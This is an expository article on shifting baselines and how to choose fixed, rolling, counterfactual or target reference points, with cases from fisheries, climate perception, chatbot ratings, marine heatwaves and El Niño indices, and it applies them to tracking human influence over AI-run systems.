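# Shifting baselines and the choice of reference points for tracking gradual change

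## What a shifting baseline is and which reference points there are

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that changes along with the thing it is used to measure. If conditions worsen slowly and people judge the present against a recent starting point, each comparison shows a small loss, and they miss the large cumulative one. The idea began in fisheries science and has since spread to research on wildlife, pollution and climate. More generally, a reference point is whatever a present value is compared with, which may be a past value, a recent average, an estimate or a required level.

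The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later changes from there. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. Suppose a stock halves every thirty years. Three scientists with successive thirty-year careers would each correctly report a loss of 50%, but over the full ninety years the stock would have fallen by 87.5%, to an eighth of its original size.

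*Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (Kahn and Friedman, 1995) reports a similar finding from interviews with 72 first, third and fifth graders in Houston, Texas. Most of the children thought it morally wrong to pollute a waterway, and two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution. Only one-third thought Houston had any, although oil refineries gave the city a distinct smell on many days and its bayous carried sewage. Kahn later explained in *Environmental Amnesia* that people recognize a polluted place by comparing it with a cleaner one, and that these children had hardly known a cleaner one.

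The Houston interviews covered one age group at one time, so they could not show a baseline moving, but they did show how people can take a bad state for an ordinary one. Kahn and Friedman suggested that the norms of whole generations could shift in this way. Kahn (2002), in *Children's Affiliations with Nature*, used five such studies to develop the idea that each generation accepts a more damaged environment as normal because it never experienced a healthier one. Pauly and Kahn differ slightly on when people form their standard. Pauly put it at the start of a career, whereas Kahn (2026), in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, puts it in childhood.

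### Two forms of forgetting

In shifting baseline syndrome, people come to accept worse conditions as normal because they lose knowledge of earlier ones. This loss can take two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what older people experienced. In personal amnesia, people lose or overwrite their own memories, so someone who lived through a decline comes to believe that things were always like this. Personal amnesia can happen within a single generation, as fast as people get used to change.

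For more than a decade after Pauly's essay, writers on conservation invoked the syndrome far more often than they tested for it. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and three colleagues set out two conditions for identifying it in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*. The environment must have changed, and the changes that people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. If both conditions hold and perceptions differ with age or experience, generational amnesia is a reasonable diagnosis. If people believe that past conditions were the same as present ones, the diagnosis is personal amnesia.

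The conditions matter because two other errors can produce similar answers in an interview. Memory illusion is remembering a change that never happened, as when older people remember better summers than the thermometer recorded. Change blindness is failing to notice a real change.

| Did the environment change? | What people believe | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Older people describe the change; younger people, who never saw the earlier state, describe less of it or none | Generational amnesia |
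| Yes | People who lived through the change think the past was like the present | Personal amnesia |
| Yes | People never noticed the change while it happened | Change blindness |
| No | People remember a change | Memory illusion |

Personal amnesia and change blindness are hard to tell apart from interview answers alone, because someone who noticed a change and forgot it and someone who never noticed it will both report that nothing happened. Memory illusion is easier to rule out, but only if the researcher has a record of the environment to compare with the interviews.

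Papworth and colleagues tested their scheme on 50 people in Yorkshire, England, by asking which birds were most common now and which had been most common in the past. They found signs of both forms of amnesia. The main evidence for the personal form was that 36% named the same three species for both periods, although the bird populations had changed. However, the sample was small and came from one place, some of the 36% may have guessed, and most people did not give the same answer for both periods.

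### What the evidence supports

In Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years, researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers listed five times as many depleted species as the young ones, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best fishing day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

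These figures are better evidence about the sea than about anyone's perception of it. A fisher's best-day catch depends on how many fish were in the water, and a fisher with fifty years at sea has had more days to choose from. Someone who has watched for longer has also seen more species disappear. An old and a young fisher could therefore hold the same belief about the Gulf of 1940 and still give these answers. Another result from the same interviews is more direct evidence about perception. Few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common or that nearshore sites had once been productive, though older people still remembered both.

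Because fishers' careers differ in length, one way to compare their answers is to ask everyone about the same period. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* uses 1970 as the starting point for all fishers, and older fishers still tended to report a larger relative decline than younger ones. Young fishers have no memory of 1970 and must rely on hearsay or assumption, which is how generational amnesia would affect their answers.

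Another way is to check the answers against records, as Papworth's conditions require. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 members of the public about long-term changes in ten British bird species and compared their answers with long-term monitoring data. Older participants' answers matched the data significantly better than younger participants' did. Older participants were also more likely to see a need for conservation action for three declining species.

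*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, containing 77 measures of perception. The studies' methods differed too much to pool the results into an average effect, so the review counted how many measures showed older people holding the higher baseline and how many showed younger people holding it. Thirteen measures were unclear because their results conflicted. Of the other 64, older people held the higher baseline in 55, or 86%. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

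Soga and Gaston acknowledge that vote counting has drawbacks. It gives a survey of a few dozen people as much weight as a survey of thousands, and a trivial difference between old and young as much weight as an enormous one. They also sorted the measures without considering statistical significance. The 86% is therefore a share of measures and doesn't show how far baselines have moved. Where individual studies reported the size of the difference, it varied widely. In one study, the youngest Italian fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while other studies found almost no difference.

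The underlying studies were also of middling quality, with an average score of 2.0 out of 5, and only half controlled for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the age difference. Publication bias is another concern. The age difference appeared in 22 of 23 measures of natural resource depletion, mainly about fish, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change. But fisheries researchers often set out to find an age difference, and those who failed may never have published, so the resource depletion result is the one to trust least at face value.

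Two more gaps would be harder to close with more studies of the same kind. No study in the review followed the same population over the years. Each questioned people of different ages at a single time, which cannot distinguish a population whose standards are sinking from one in which young and old have always seen things differently. Many of the studies also asked how much change people had perceived, which is only an indirect measure of what they consider normal and is again affected by the problem of unequal careers. Most also lacked detailed historical records for their sites. Soga and Gaston doubt that memory illusion had much effect, because nearly all the sites really were deteriorating. This is a good reason to think that older people did not invent the decline, but a weaker reason to think that they do not exaggerate it.

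The direction of the effect is fairly well supported among the farmers and fishers who supplied about four-fifths of the measures, but its size is unknown.

Baselines can in principle move upward too. Younger people held the higher baseline in nine of the 64 clear measures, though most of those differences were not statistically significant. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues widened the concept to include recovery as well as loss in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, and surveyed 1,018 people in the Chinese city of Harbin to see how it applied there.

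### Whether experts are affected

Pauly's original claim was about scientists, but most of the evidence on professionals contradicts it. In one test, researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitored birds, managed them or set targets for them across England. They asked how abundant each of six species was now, had been at its peak, and ought to be. Experience had no significant effect on any of the three answers. A sample of 44 could have missed a real effect, so the researchers also calculated what a larger sample might have detected, and concluded that any difference would be too small to matter much in practice.

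Interviews with 54 people who knew the coral reefs of the Florida Keys, nearly all of them professional scientists, gave a similar result. Young and old agreed on a baseline of about 33% coral cover, dated to around 1972, even though they had seen different reefs. Of those over 60, 96% had seen a reef dominated by *Acropora*, the branching corals that once built much of its structure, while 70% of those under 40 never had. The younger scientists had presumably learned the baseline from their training and published surveys rather than from their own dives.

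Agreement of this kind shows that knowledge has passed from one generation to the next, but the agreed figure may still be a poor baseline, because a whole profession can share a starting point that is too late. Most of the scientists interviewed were alive in 1972, and people had been altering the reefs before then. Still, the two studies make it hard to argue that baselines shift wherever change is slow. Baselines seem to shift less where people keep records and newcomers learn from them.

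Records help only if someone compares the present with the right part of them. In *Reversing personal and institutional shifting baseline syndromes*, Gilchrist discusses Britain's national parks and distinguishes a personal form of the syndrome from an institutional one. The institutional form can occur without anyone forgetting the past. An agency may have a century of data, but if its annual report compares each year only with the year before, its readers are in much the same position as Pauly's scientists.

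### Four kinds of reference point

Whoever designs such a report has four kinds of reference point to choose from, and a household's gas bill is enough to illustrate them.

A fixed baseline is a reference point set at one past date or period and not updated. For example, a household might compare this winter's gas use with that of its first winter in the house. A rolling baseline is recomputed from recent years, so the household might compare this winter with the average of the last three. A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what the present value would be had one cause been absent. If the household insulated its roof last summer, it may want to know how much gas it would have burned this winter without the insulation. It can't read this off an old bill, because earlier winters were warmer or colder, so it has to estimate it. A normative target is a level someone judges good enough,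 regardless of past values. The household might decide to spend no more than a twentieth of its income on heating.

The four reference points can give different results for the same winter, all of them correct, because each is used to answer a different question. Gas use may be a third higher than in the first year, slightly lower than the recent average, well below what it would have been without insulation, and still more than the household can afford.

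With generational amnesia, each generation uses a fixed baseline with a late date. Over a century, these successive baselines amount to a rolling baseline that nobody chose. Fixing a date therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. In some cases, the law requires managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of some twenty years earlier, when it was already depleted.

### Human influence as the thing to be measured

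Anyone who wants to track how much say people keep over systems that AI increasingly runs also has to choose a reference point. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state as AI replaces people step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems serve people tolerably well today partly because they cannot run without human labor and thought, and that each replacement weakens this dependence without any AI system having to seize power. Growth and apparent prosperity could hide the loss. Human influence here means people's ability to change what a system does, as distinct from their formal presence in it. An official who signs every decision an AI system proposes, and could not in practice refuse one, is formally present but has no influence. Suppose people overturned 4% of such a system's decisions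 this year. That is slightly below last year's 5% but far below the 30% of a decade ago. Even the larger drop might be no cause for alarm if the system now makes fewer mistakes and people could still step in whenever they wanted to. The figure means little until someone has decided what to compare it with. Kulveit and colleagues propose a range of possible metrics but concede that many of the systems in question lack external reference points.

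## Allowing for how fast people get used to change

If nobody chooses a reference point for human influence, people will probably compare the present with their own sense of what is normal. Public alarm could then serve as a warning, but only if that sense changes more slowly than conditions decline. In a few settings, researchers have measured how quickly people come to judge changed conditions normal, a process called renormalization.

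### Adaptation levels

According to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, people judge a thing against the average of what they have experienced before. That average is their adaptation level, and anything at that level produces no reaction. A dim room looks dark to someone who has just come in from the sun and ordinary to someone who has sat in it for a while. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how the theory spread from the study of color vision to psychology and economics.

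A plain average gives a dinner eaten last year as much weight as one eaten last week. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe a common refinement that favors recent experience:

new level = *a* × latest experience + (1 − *a*) × old level

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast people adapt. In one example *a* is 0.5, and someone used to selling three encyclopedias a day has a good day on Tuesday when they sell five. After they sell twelve on Wednesday and four on Thursday, they are used to selling six a day, so Friday, when they sell five, is a bad day.

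Under this formula, people's alarm at a slow decline depends on its pace and hardly at all on the total loss. If conditions worsen by the same amount *g* every year, the adaptation level follows them down, and the gap between the two settles at *g*/*a*. With *a* at 0.5 and a loss of one point a year, people feel a shortfall of about two points in the tenth year and still feel about two points in the fiftieth, when the real loss has reached fifty.

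The theory is too simple in several ways. Frederick and Loewenstein mention Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in 1917 and judged their circumstances against it for the rest of their lives, so one memorable state can outweigh decades of later experience. Replication Index (2026) objects that the theory cannot explain lasting happiness, such as that of couples who are content together for fifty years. People can also become jaded, which differs from a shift in their level. A prisoner who has got used to a small cell may care a great deal about getting a slightly larger one, whereas a jaded prisoner no longer cares. A public whose level has shifted would still react to the next loss, but a jaded public might not.

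### How long unusual weather stays remarkable

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people get used to changes in temperature. They collected all 2.18 billion tweets with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016 and counted those that contained weather words in each county and week. The more people tweeted about the weather, the more remarkable they presumably found it.

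The researchers compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990, the earliest decade in their data. Since then, some places and seasons had warmed a lot, some had barely changed and some had cooled. Two counties could therefore have equally unusual weeks even though one had seen many such weeks lately and the other almost none. If people get used to unusual temperatures, the county that had seen more of them lately should produce fewer tweets.

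To find out how far back this experience mattered, Moore and colleagues used a distributed lag model, which estimates the effect of a week's departure from the 1981–1990 average together with the effects of departures over the previous fifteen years. In cold weather, a week 3°C colder than that average prompted extra comment, but this effect disappeared in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

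People were no longer surprised by weather like that of two to eight years earlier, and the years from two to four counted most. Moore and colleagues treated a weighted average of those years as the baseline people had learned. This rolling baseline moves much faster than one generation replaces another.

People might stop commenting on the heat because they have adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, and it no longer bothers them, or because they have come to expect it but suffer as much as before. To separate these explanations, Moore and colleagues measured mood in tweets that contained no weather words, using two standard methods for scoring positive and negative language. Extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after comment had returned to normal. People were no longer surprised by the temperatures, but the researchers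 found no sign that they had adapted. This only partly fits Helson's theory, under which the discomfort should have faded too. However, mood on Twitter is a narrow measure of harm, and people may have adapted in ways that it misses.

Moore and colleagues then applied the learned baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. By 2100, the United States is much warmer than its 1981–2010 average. Measured against the learned baseline, however, years are on average only slightly warmer than people expect, and about 26% are cooler. As with a steady loss, steady warming leaves a constant gap between current conditions and the baseline. If the country warmed by half a degree per decade and people's baseline lay on average four years back, they would notice 0.2 degrees of warming in both the 2030s and the 2090s.

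This projection extends a pattern from less than three years of tweets to temperatures that the tweeters had never experienced. The researchers also inferred the adjustment by comparing places and seasons rather than by following the same people over time. Their result covers average temperatures, and they suggest that storms, floods and wildfires may stay remarkable for longer. Someone who no longer tweets about a hot week may also still know that summers used to be cooler. However, in a preliminary test, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across counties varied with how much each county had warmed relative to the learned baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s.

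### When standards rise

Users of AI models often complain that a model has become worse, and sometimes the company has changed it. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the users might have changed instead. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a request, read answers from two language models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. All the votes they analyzed compared frozen models, meaning versions that their developers had published as fixed.

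Voters became less willing to call an answer acceptable, but their view of which answer was better did not change. For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The ranking of the models held steady over the same period, apart from some movement in the first months, when few people voted. In 2024, voters who picked a winner picked the stronger model as often in August as in January.

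Chen and colleagues checked whether easier explanations, such as harder requests or a different crowd of voters, would account for the rise.

| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Easy English requests only | 1.30 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
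| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The same voters became harsher, which a change in who was voting cannot explain. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so they must have formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using other AI products. Encountering a strong model once did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, which fits the idea that standards rise gradually.

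The obvious cause is that AI had improved. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that went to "both are bad" rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues cannot prove that better models raised people's standards, because model quality rose almost in a straight line over time, and many other things may have done the same. Their data don't include the text of the requests, and they identify voters by network address, which several people can share. The votes also can't show whether people demanded more of the answers or read them more closely.

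Renormalization can lower standards, as it did in the fisheries Pauly described when stocks shrank, or raise them, as it did on Chatbot Arena when models improved. Ratings that fall or stay level may therefore reflect a change in the raters.

### Using frozen references to correct for drift

Because the frozen models did not change, Chen and colleagues could use them to measure the drift and remove it. They took eighteen models with enough votes, seventeen of which seemed to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the month-by-month shift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This cut the average rise in those votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction would also remove the effect of harder requests if these affected all models alike. Its success therefore doesn't prove that voters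 had become pickier, but that hardly matters to someone who only wants a comparable series.

An indicator of human influence that relies on expert ratings could use the same method. The designer would store a set of case files, each describing how much control people had over a decision, and mix them in with the new cases every year. Suppose the average rating for current cases is 6 out of 10 in both 2027 and 2032, but the average for the stored cases rises from 6 to 7. Raters have become a point more generous, so human influence in current cases has fallen by about a point on the 2027 standard, even though the published average has not changed. This correction assumes that raters' standards shift equally for old and new cases, and it could fail if, for example, the stored cases come to seem dated.

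Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected figure as well, because people's needs may really have changed. If citizens come to want more control over AI systems than they did in 2027, a measure of their current satisfaction should reflect that.

### Categories that widen and narrow

Even a count can drift if people decide what to include in it. For *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began reducing the share of blue dots for some students, from 50% to 6%. Those students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Other students did the same even when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, or offered $10 to the five most consistent participants.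 In further studies, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject ambiguous research proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare.

Levari and colleagues were mainly interested in why people who reduce a social problem may fail to notice their success. In a slow loss, the problem would more likely become more common, and they tested that case with 22 students. When blue dots became more common, the students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. If an agency counts the cases each year in which staff "could not realistically override" an AI system, assessors may stop counting the milder cases as such cases become common. The total would then understate the growth of the problem.

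This effect is less general than the original experiments suggested. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, had found the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, participants who learned after each image whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare disease. Without feedback, participants leaned slightly the other way, but the difference was not statistically significant. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments in which the concept widened when people judged women's body size but not men's. Because the direction of drift varies, a designer can't simply subtract it, but can write down the criteria for each category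 and have assessors re-score old cases.

### Making a slow change easier to see

Changing how a gradual trend is displayed can make it more noticeable. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 799 people in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Some saw a graph of a fictional town's winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph of whether the town's lake froze each winter. The researchers matched the two datasets so that the trends were equally strong.

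People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Data from real lakes gave a similar result. Across the main experiments, the difference was a modest 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54).

Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% thought the pattern changed at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The change was gradual, so Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion". One objection is that the graph works by misleading people. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", since both graphs represent the same amount of warming. That answers the charge of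 choosing data selectively, but viewers may still believe in a sudden break that never happened and look for its cause in the wrong year. *Know Your Stripes?* (2025) found a related problem with climate stripes, which show each year's temperature as a colored bar. People seeing them for the first time gave higher and less accurate estimates of temperature change.

A yes-or-no record can still be useful if it appears beside the continuous series. To track human influence, an agency might report each year whether staff stopped an AI system within an hour during a drill, and how long they took. The agency should choose the one-hour limit before it sees the results because, unlike the freezing point of water, the limit is its own choice, and changing it can make the apparent break come earlier or later.

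### What adjustment time to assume

Until someone measures it directly, a designer can reasonably assume that people will stop remarking on a lasting change in human influence within about five years. This figure comes from how people respond to weather, and it could be too long or too short. Standards on Chatbot Arena moved measurably within months, which suggests a shorter period. But Frederick and Loewenstein cite a proposal that people adapt more slowly to deteriorations than to improvements, in which case they would take longer to get used to losing influence. That loss may also come with an improvement, such as a quicker decision, and people may get used to the convenience without ever noticing the loss.

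Because people adjust this quickly, public alarm can warn of a sudden loss but not of a slow one. If the share of an AI system's decisions that people overturn fell from 30% to 5% in a single year, those who worked with it would probably notice. If the same fall were spread over 25 years, it would be one point a year, and people whose baseline lay four years back would never see a gap of more than about four points. Ordinary yearly variation could easily hide that. A survey of how worried people are would have the same weakness. Moore and colleagues estimated that the baseline reaches back as far as eight years, so an indicator has to compare the present with an earlier time than that to reveal a slow loss.

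None of these studies measured control over an institution, and slow loss of control may in one respect be harder to detect than heat. Hot weather kept worsening people's mood after they had stopped mentioning it, so the researchers could check mood as well as what people said. But people who lose influence over a system that serves them well may feel no discomfort until they want something it doesn't provide. Their silence and contentment wouldn't show that they could still change the system, so the designer would have to test this directly, for instance by asking officials to reverse a sample of decisions and recording how often they succeed.

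## Choosing between a fixed and a rolling baseline

A fixed baseline shows a slow loss more clearly every year because the time between the baseline and the present keeps growing. A rolling baseline stays a constant time behind the present, which hides a steady loss but makes a sudden one easier to see.

### The same decline against two baselines

Suppose an index starts at 100 and falls by 2 points a year, reaching 60 after twenty years. Against a fixed baseline of 100, the gap is 40 points and grows by 2 every year. Against a rolling baseline that averages the previous five years (70, 68, 66, 64 and 62), the gap is only 6 points, the same as it was ten years earlier.

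The same holds for any steady decline. If a series falls by *b* a year, last year's value was *b* higher than this year's, the value two years ago was 2*b* higher, and so on back to *L* years ago, when it was *Lb* higher. The average of those *L* years therefore exceeds the present value by

*b*(1 + 2 + … + *L*)/*L* = *b*(*L* + 1)/2

With *b* = 2 and *L* = 5, this gives a gap of 6. The gap doesn't depend on the level of the series or the length of the decline, so it stays the same however far the series has fallen, and changes only when the pace of decline changes.

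| Year | Value | Gap to the starting value | Gap to the average of the previous five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| 25, if the yearly loss doubles after year 20 | 40 | 60 | 12 |
| 25, if the decline stops after year 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

When the yearly loss doubles, the rolling gap climbs from 6 to 12 over five years and then stays at 12. The gap keeps widening only if the decline keeps speeding up. If each year's loss is one point larger than the last, for example, the gap grows by 3 points a year. When the decline stops, the gap closes within five years, although the index has recovered none of the 40 points. Someone who saw only the rolling comparison could easily mistake the closing gap for a recovery.

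Suppose an agency wants a warning whenever the index is more than 10 points below its baseline. With the five-year average, a steady decline of 2 points a year never triggers the warning, but a 7-point loss in a single year does. With the fixed baseline, the warning starts in the sixth year and continues every year after that, so it can't reveal a sudden drop in year fifteen.

A longer window reduces the first problem. With a thirty-year average, the steady gap would be 31 points instead of 6. But the agency would need thirty years of data before it could make its first comparison.

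### The dispute over marine heatwaves

Marine scientists have argued since 2023 about which of these faults matters more. A marine heatwave is a period of unusually warm water, which can bleach corals, kill seaweed and close fisheries. Under the most common definition, the water must stay above the 90th percentile for at least five days in a row, meaning it is warmer than 90% of the readings for that place and time of year during the baseline period. Many studies use a baseline of 1982–2011, the first thirty full years of satellite records.

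As the oceans warm, more days exceed a fixed heatwave threshold. In *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023) warn that with such a threshold the oceans would eventually reach a "perpetual heatwave" state. They cite a US government report that found marine heatwaves in the Gulf of Maine for more than 80% of 2021. The gulf has been warming by over 0.3°C a decade, so a fisheries manager could not tell from the 80% figure whether hot spells had become more frequent or the whole gulf had become warmer.

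A fishery manager needs to know whether high temperatures come from a brief hot spell or from steady warming, because the remedies differ. A fishery can stop for a few weeks during a hot spell, but steady warming may force it to move to other grounds or catch other species, with new permits and gear. Amaya and colleagues would therefore reserve "marine heatwave" for temperatures that are extreme relative to a rolling baseline, which they call a shifting baseline. They would call the slow change a "long-term temperature trend" and the two together "total heat exposure". They compare the combination to storm surges on top of a rising sea. They also worry that the public will become desensitized if conditions are always called extreme.

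Other marine scientists replied six weeks later in the same journal, *Nature*. They pointed out that the biological damage from marine heatwaves has become more frequent and more severe, and that a fixed baseline reflects this. They argued that a rolling baseline could give the false impression that extremes and their effects will hardly change, and that it artificially separates warming from hot spells. A coral at its heat limit responds to the temperature of the water, regardless of how much of that temperature comes from the long-term trend.

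People from both sides then examined the choice together in *Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They looked at the first hundred studies from a search for marine heatwaves. Of these, 96 used only a fixed baseline, two used only a detrended one, and two compared both. Detrending means subtracting the long-term trend from the data before counting extremes.

They also simulated 200 years of daily temperatures at one ocean location, with 3°C of gradually accelerating warming and no change in the size of day-to-day swings. With a fixed 1982–2011 baseline, 10% of days in that period counted as heatwave days by definition, and the share then rose toward nearly all days. With a rolling baseline of the previous thirty years, the share rose only from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100. It exceeded 10% because a rolling average lags behind a warming sea, and it grew because the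 warming sped up. When they removed the correct trend, the share stayed at 10% throughout.

Detrending worked well here because the researchers had created the trend and knew its shape. When they removed a straight line instead of the true curve, the results showed changes in heatwaves that had not happened. Analysts of real data have to guess the trend's shape. *Marine Heatwaves in the Arabian Sea* (2026), which looks for the causes of individual heatwaves, removes a straight line from 42 years of readings at each location.

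A rolling percentile can conceal growing volatility as well as a trend. If temperatures begin to swing more widely, the threshold rises too, so the share of days above it barely changes even though the hot days get hotter. An indicator that flags the worst tenth of recent results has the same defect, because about a tenth of results will always qualify.

*Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea* (Rosselló, Pascual and Combes, 2023) found that a fixed baseline produced so many heatwave days that the measure lost much of its meaning, and that only a rolling baseline kept heatwaves rare. In the North Sea, Gimenez et al. (2024) found that a rolling baseline removed the upward trend in the frequency of heatwaves but not in their duration.

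The two camps largely agree on these numbers but disagree about what "heatwave" should mean. The record of damage supports using the fixed baseline as a guide to harm. Heatwaves now hurt habitat-forming species such as corals and kelp in more places each year, and a $150 million snow crab fishery closed for the first time in 2022. Part of the increase may be due to more scientists looking for damage, though that doesn't easily explain closed fisheries.

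How well a baseline predicts harm also depends on how fast the affected species adapt. Generation times in the sea range from hours for microbes to decades for whales, so adaptation can take from weeks to centuries. A rolling baseline may suit a species that adapts within a few years, while a fixed one suits corals better. When the speed of adaptation is unknown, Smith and colleagues consider the fixed baseline the more cautious choice.

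When an indicator saturates, scientists can sometimes keep the old baseline and add higher grades, as the US government's coral monitoring program did when it introduced three more alert levels for unprecedented heat. An agency whose indicator of human influence had been on "red" for years could add grades beyond red. If it moved the baseline instead, the same conditions might be rated green.

### How climate normals move

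Weather services use a compromise between a fixed and a rolling baseline. They call a month warm or dry by comparing it with a climate normal, which is a thirty-year average of temperature, rainfall or another variable. Thirty years should be long enough to average out most of the variation between years and decades. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, recommends that services update the period at the start of each decade. The current normal covers 1991–2020 and replaced 1981–2010.

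A normal is therefore fixed for ten years and then jumps. Suppose a town warms steadily by 0.2°C a decade. At the end of 2020, the midpoint of the old normal was 25 years back, so a typical month was 0.5°C above normal. Switching to the new normal, whose midpoint was only 15 years back, reduced that difference to 0.3°C without any change in the weather.

The newer normal is more useful to a farmer choosing what to plant, because it better describes the climate the crop will grow in. But it is a poor measure of how much the climate has changed, so WMO also recommends reporting long-term change against a fixed period, 1961–1990. International temperature goals use an even earlier, pre-industrial period.

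### The new El Niño index

In one case, even regularly updating the baseline did not keep up. El Niño is a periodic warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that alters rainfall around the world, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Governments and aid agencies use official declarations of these events to decide when to prepare for floods or drought. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) long relied on the Oceanic Niño Index, which is the three-month average difference between the sea surface temperature in one part of the Pacific, the Niño 3.4 region, and its thirty-year average. A value of 0.5°C above average indicates El Niño, and 0.5°C below average indicates La Niña.

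For years well in the past, NOAA could center the thirty-year average on the year being assessed. For recent years, half of that thirty-year window lies in the future, so NOAA had to use an older and cooler average. This made El Niño easier to declare and La Niña harder. The tropical ocean is warming by about 0.11°C a decade, and according to WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026), thirty years of warming at that rate would shift the effective threshold by about 0.3°C, more than half of the 0.5°C threshold itself.

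The bias may have had serious consequences in 2016–17. A La Niña barely passed NOAA's threshold and fell short of Australia's stricter one, although winds and rainfall indicated a moderate event. NOAA declared a La Niña but Australia's weather bureau initially did not, so early-warning systems in East Africa received mixed signals. By June 2017, crop failures, livestock deaths and hunger during the drought that followed had affected 26.5 million people in the Horn of Africa. WMO argues that a clearer signal could have led to earlier action, but acknowledges that conditions in the Indian Ocean also contributed to the drought.

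Past values of the old index also kept changing. NOAA updated the average every five years, and each update changed the values for the latest fifteen years. In *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events*, L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues (2024) recalculated the record since 1950 using different thirty-year periods as the baseline. They found more El Niños with older, cooler baselines and more La Niñas with recent, warmer ones. A later baseline could therefore change how an event in the 1950s was classified, although the conditions people experienced then stayed the same.

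On February 1, 2026, NOAA switched to the Relative Oceanic Niño Index, which compares the Niño 3.4 region with the rest of the tropics at the same time:

relative index = (Niño 3.4 departure − tropical average departure) × *s*

The tropical average covers the ocean between 20°N and 20°S. If the Niño 3.4 region is 1.5°C above its thirty-year average and the tropics as a whole are 0.4°C above theirs, the difference is 1.1°C. Such differences vary less than the old index did, so multiplying them by the scaling factor *s* makes them vary as much, and the 0.5°C thresholds still apply. If *s* were 1.2, the index would be about 1.3°C. Both departures still depend on a thirty-year average. An outdated average inflates both, so the subtraction cancels most of the error.

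The subtraction also has a physical basis. The tropical oceans as a whole determine the temperature of the air high above the tropics, which is nearly the same everywhere. Rain clouds form where the water is warm compared with the rest of the tropics, so warming every tropical sea by the same amount would not by itself produce El Niño's effects. L'Heureux and colleagues found that the relative index explained about 5–10% more of the variation in winter rainfall in parts of the southern United States and eastern Australia.

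NOAA's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) reports that the El Niño of 2023–24 peaked at 1.5°C on the new index, compared with 2.1°C on the old one. The switch removed three weak El Niño winters from the historical record and added one. This was a single revision, and later updates of the thirty-year average should cause fewer changes than earlier updates did.

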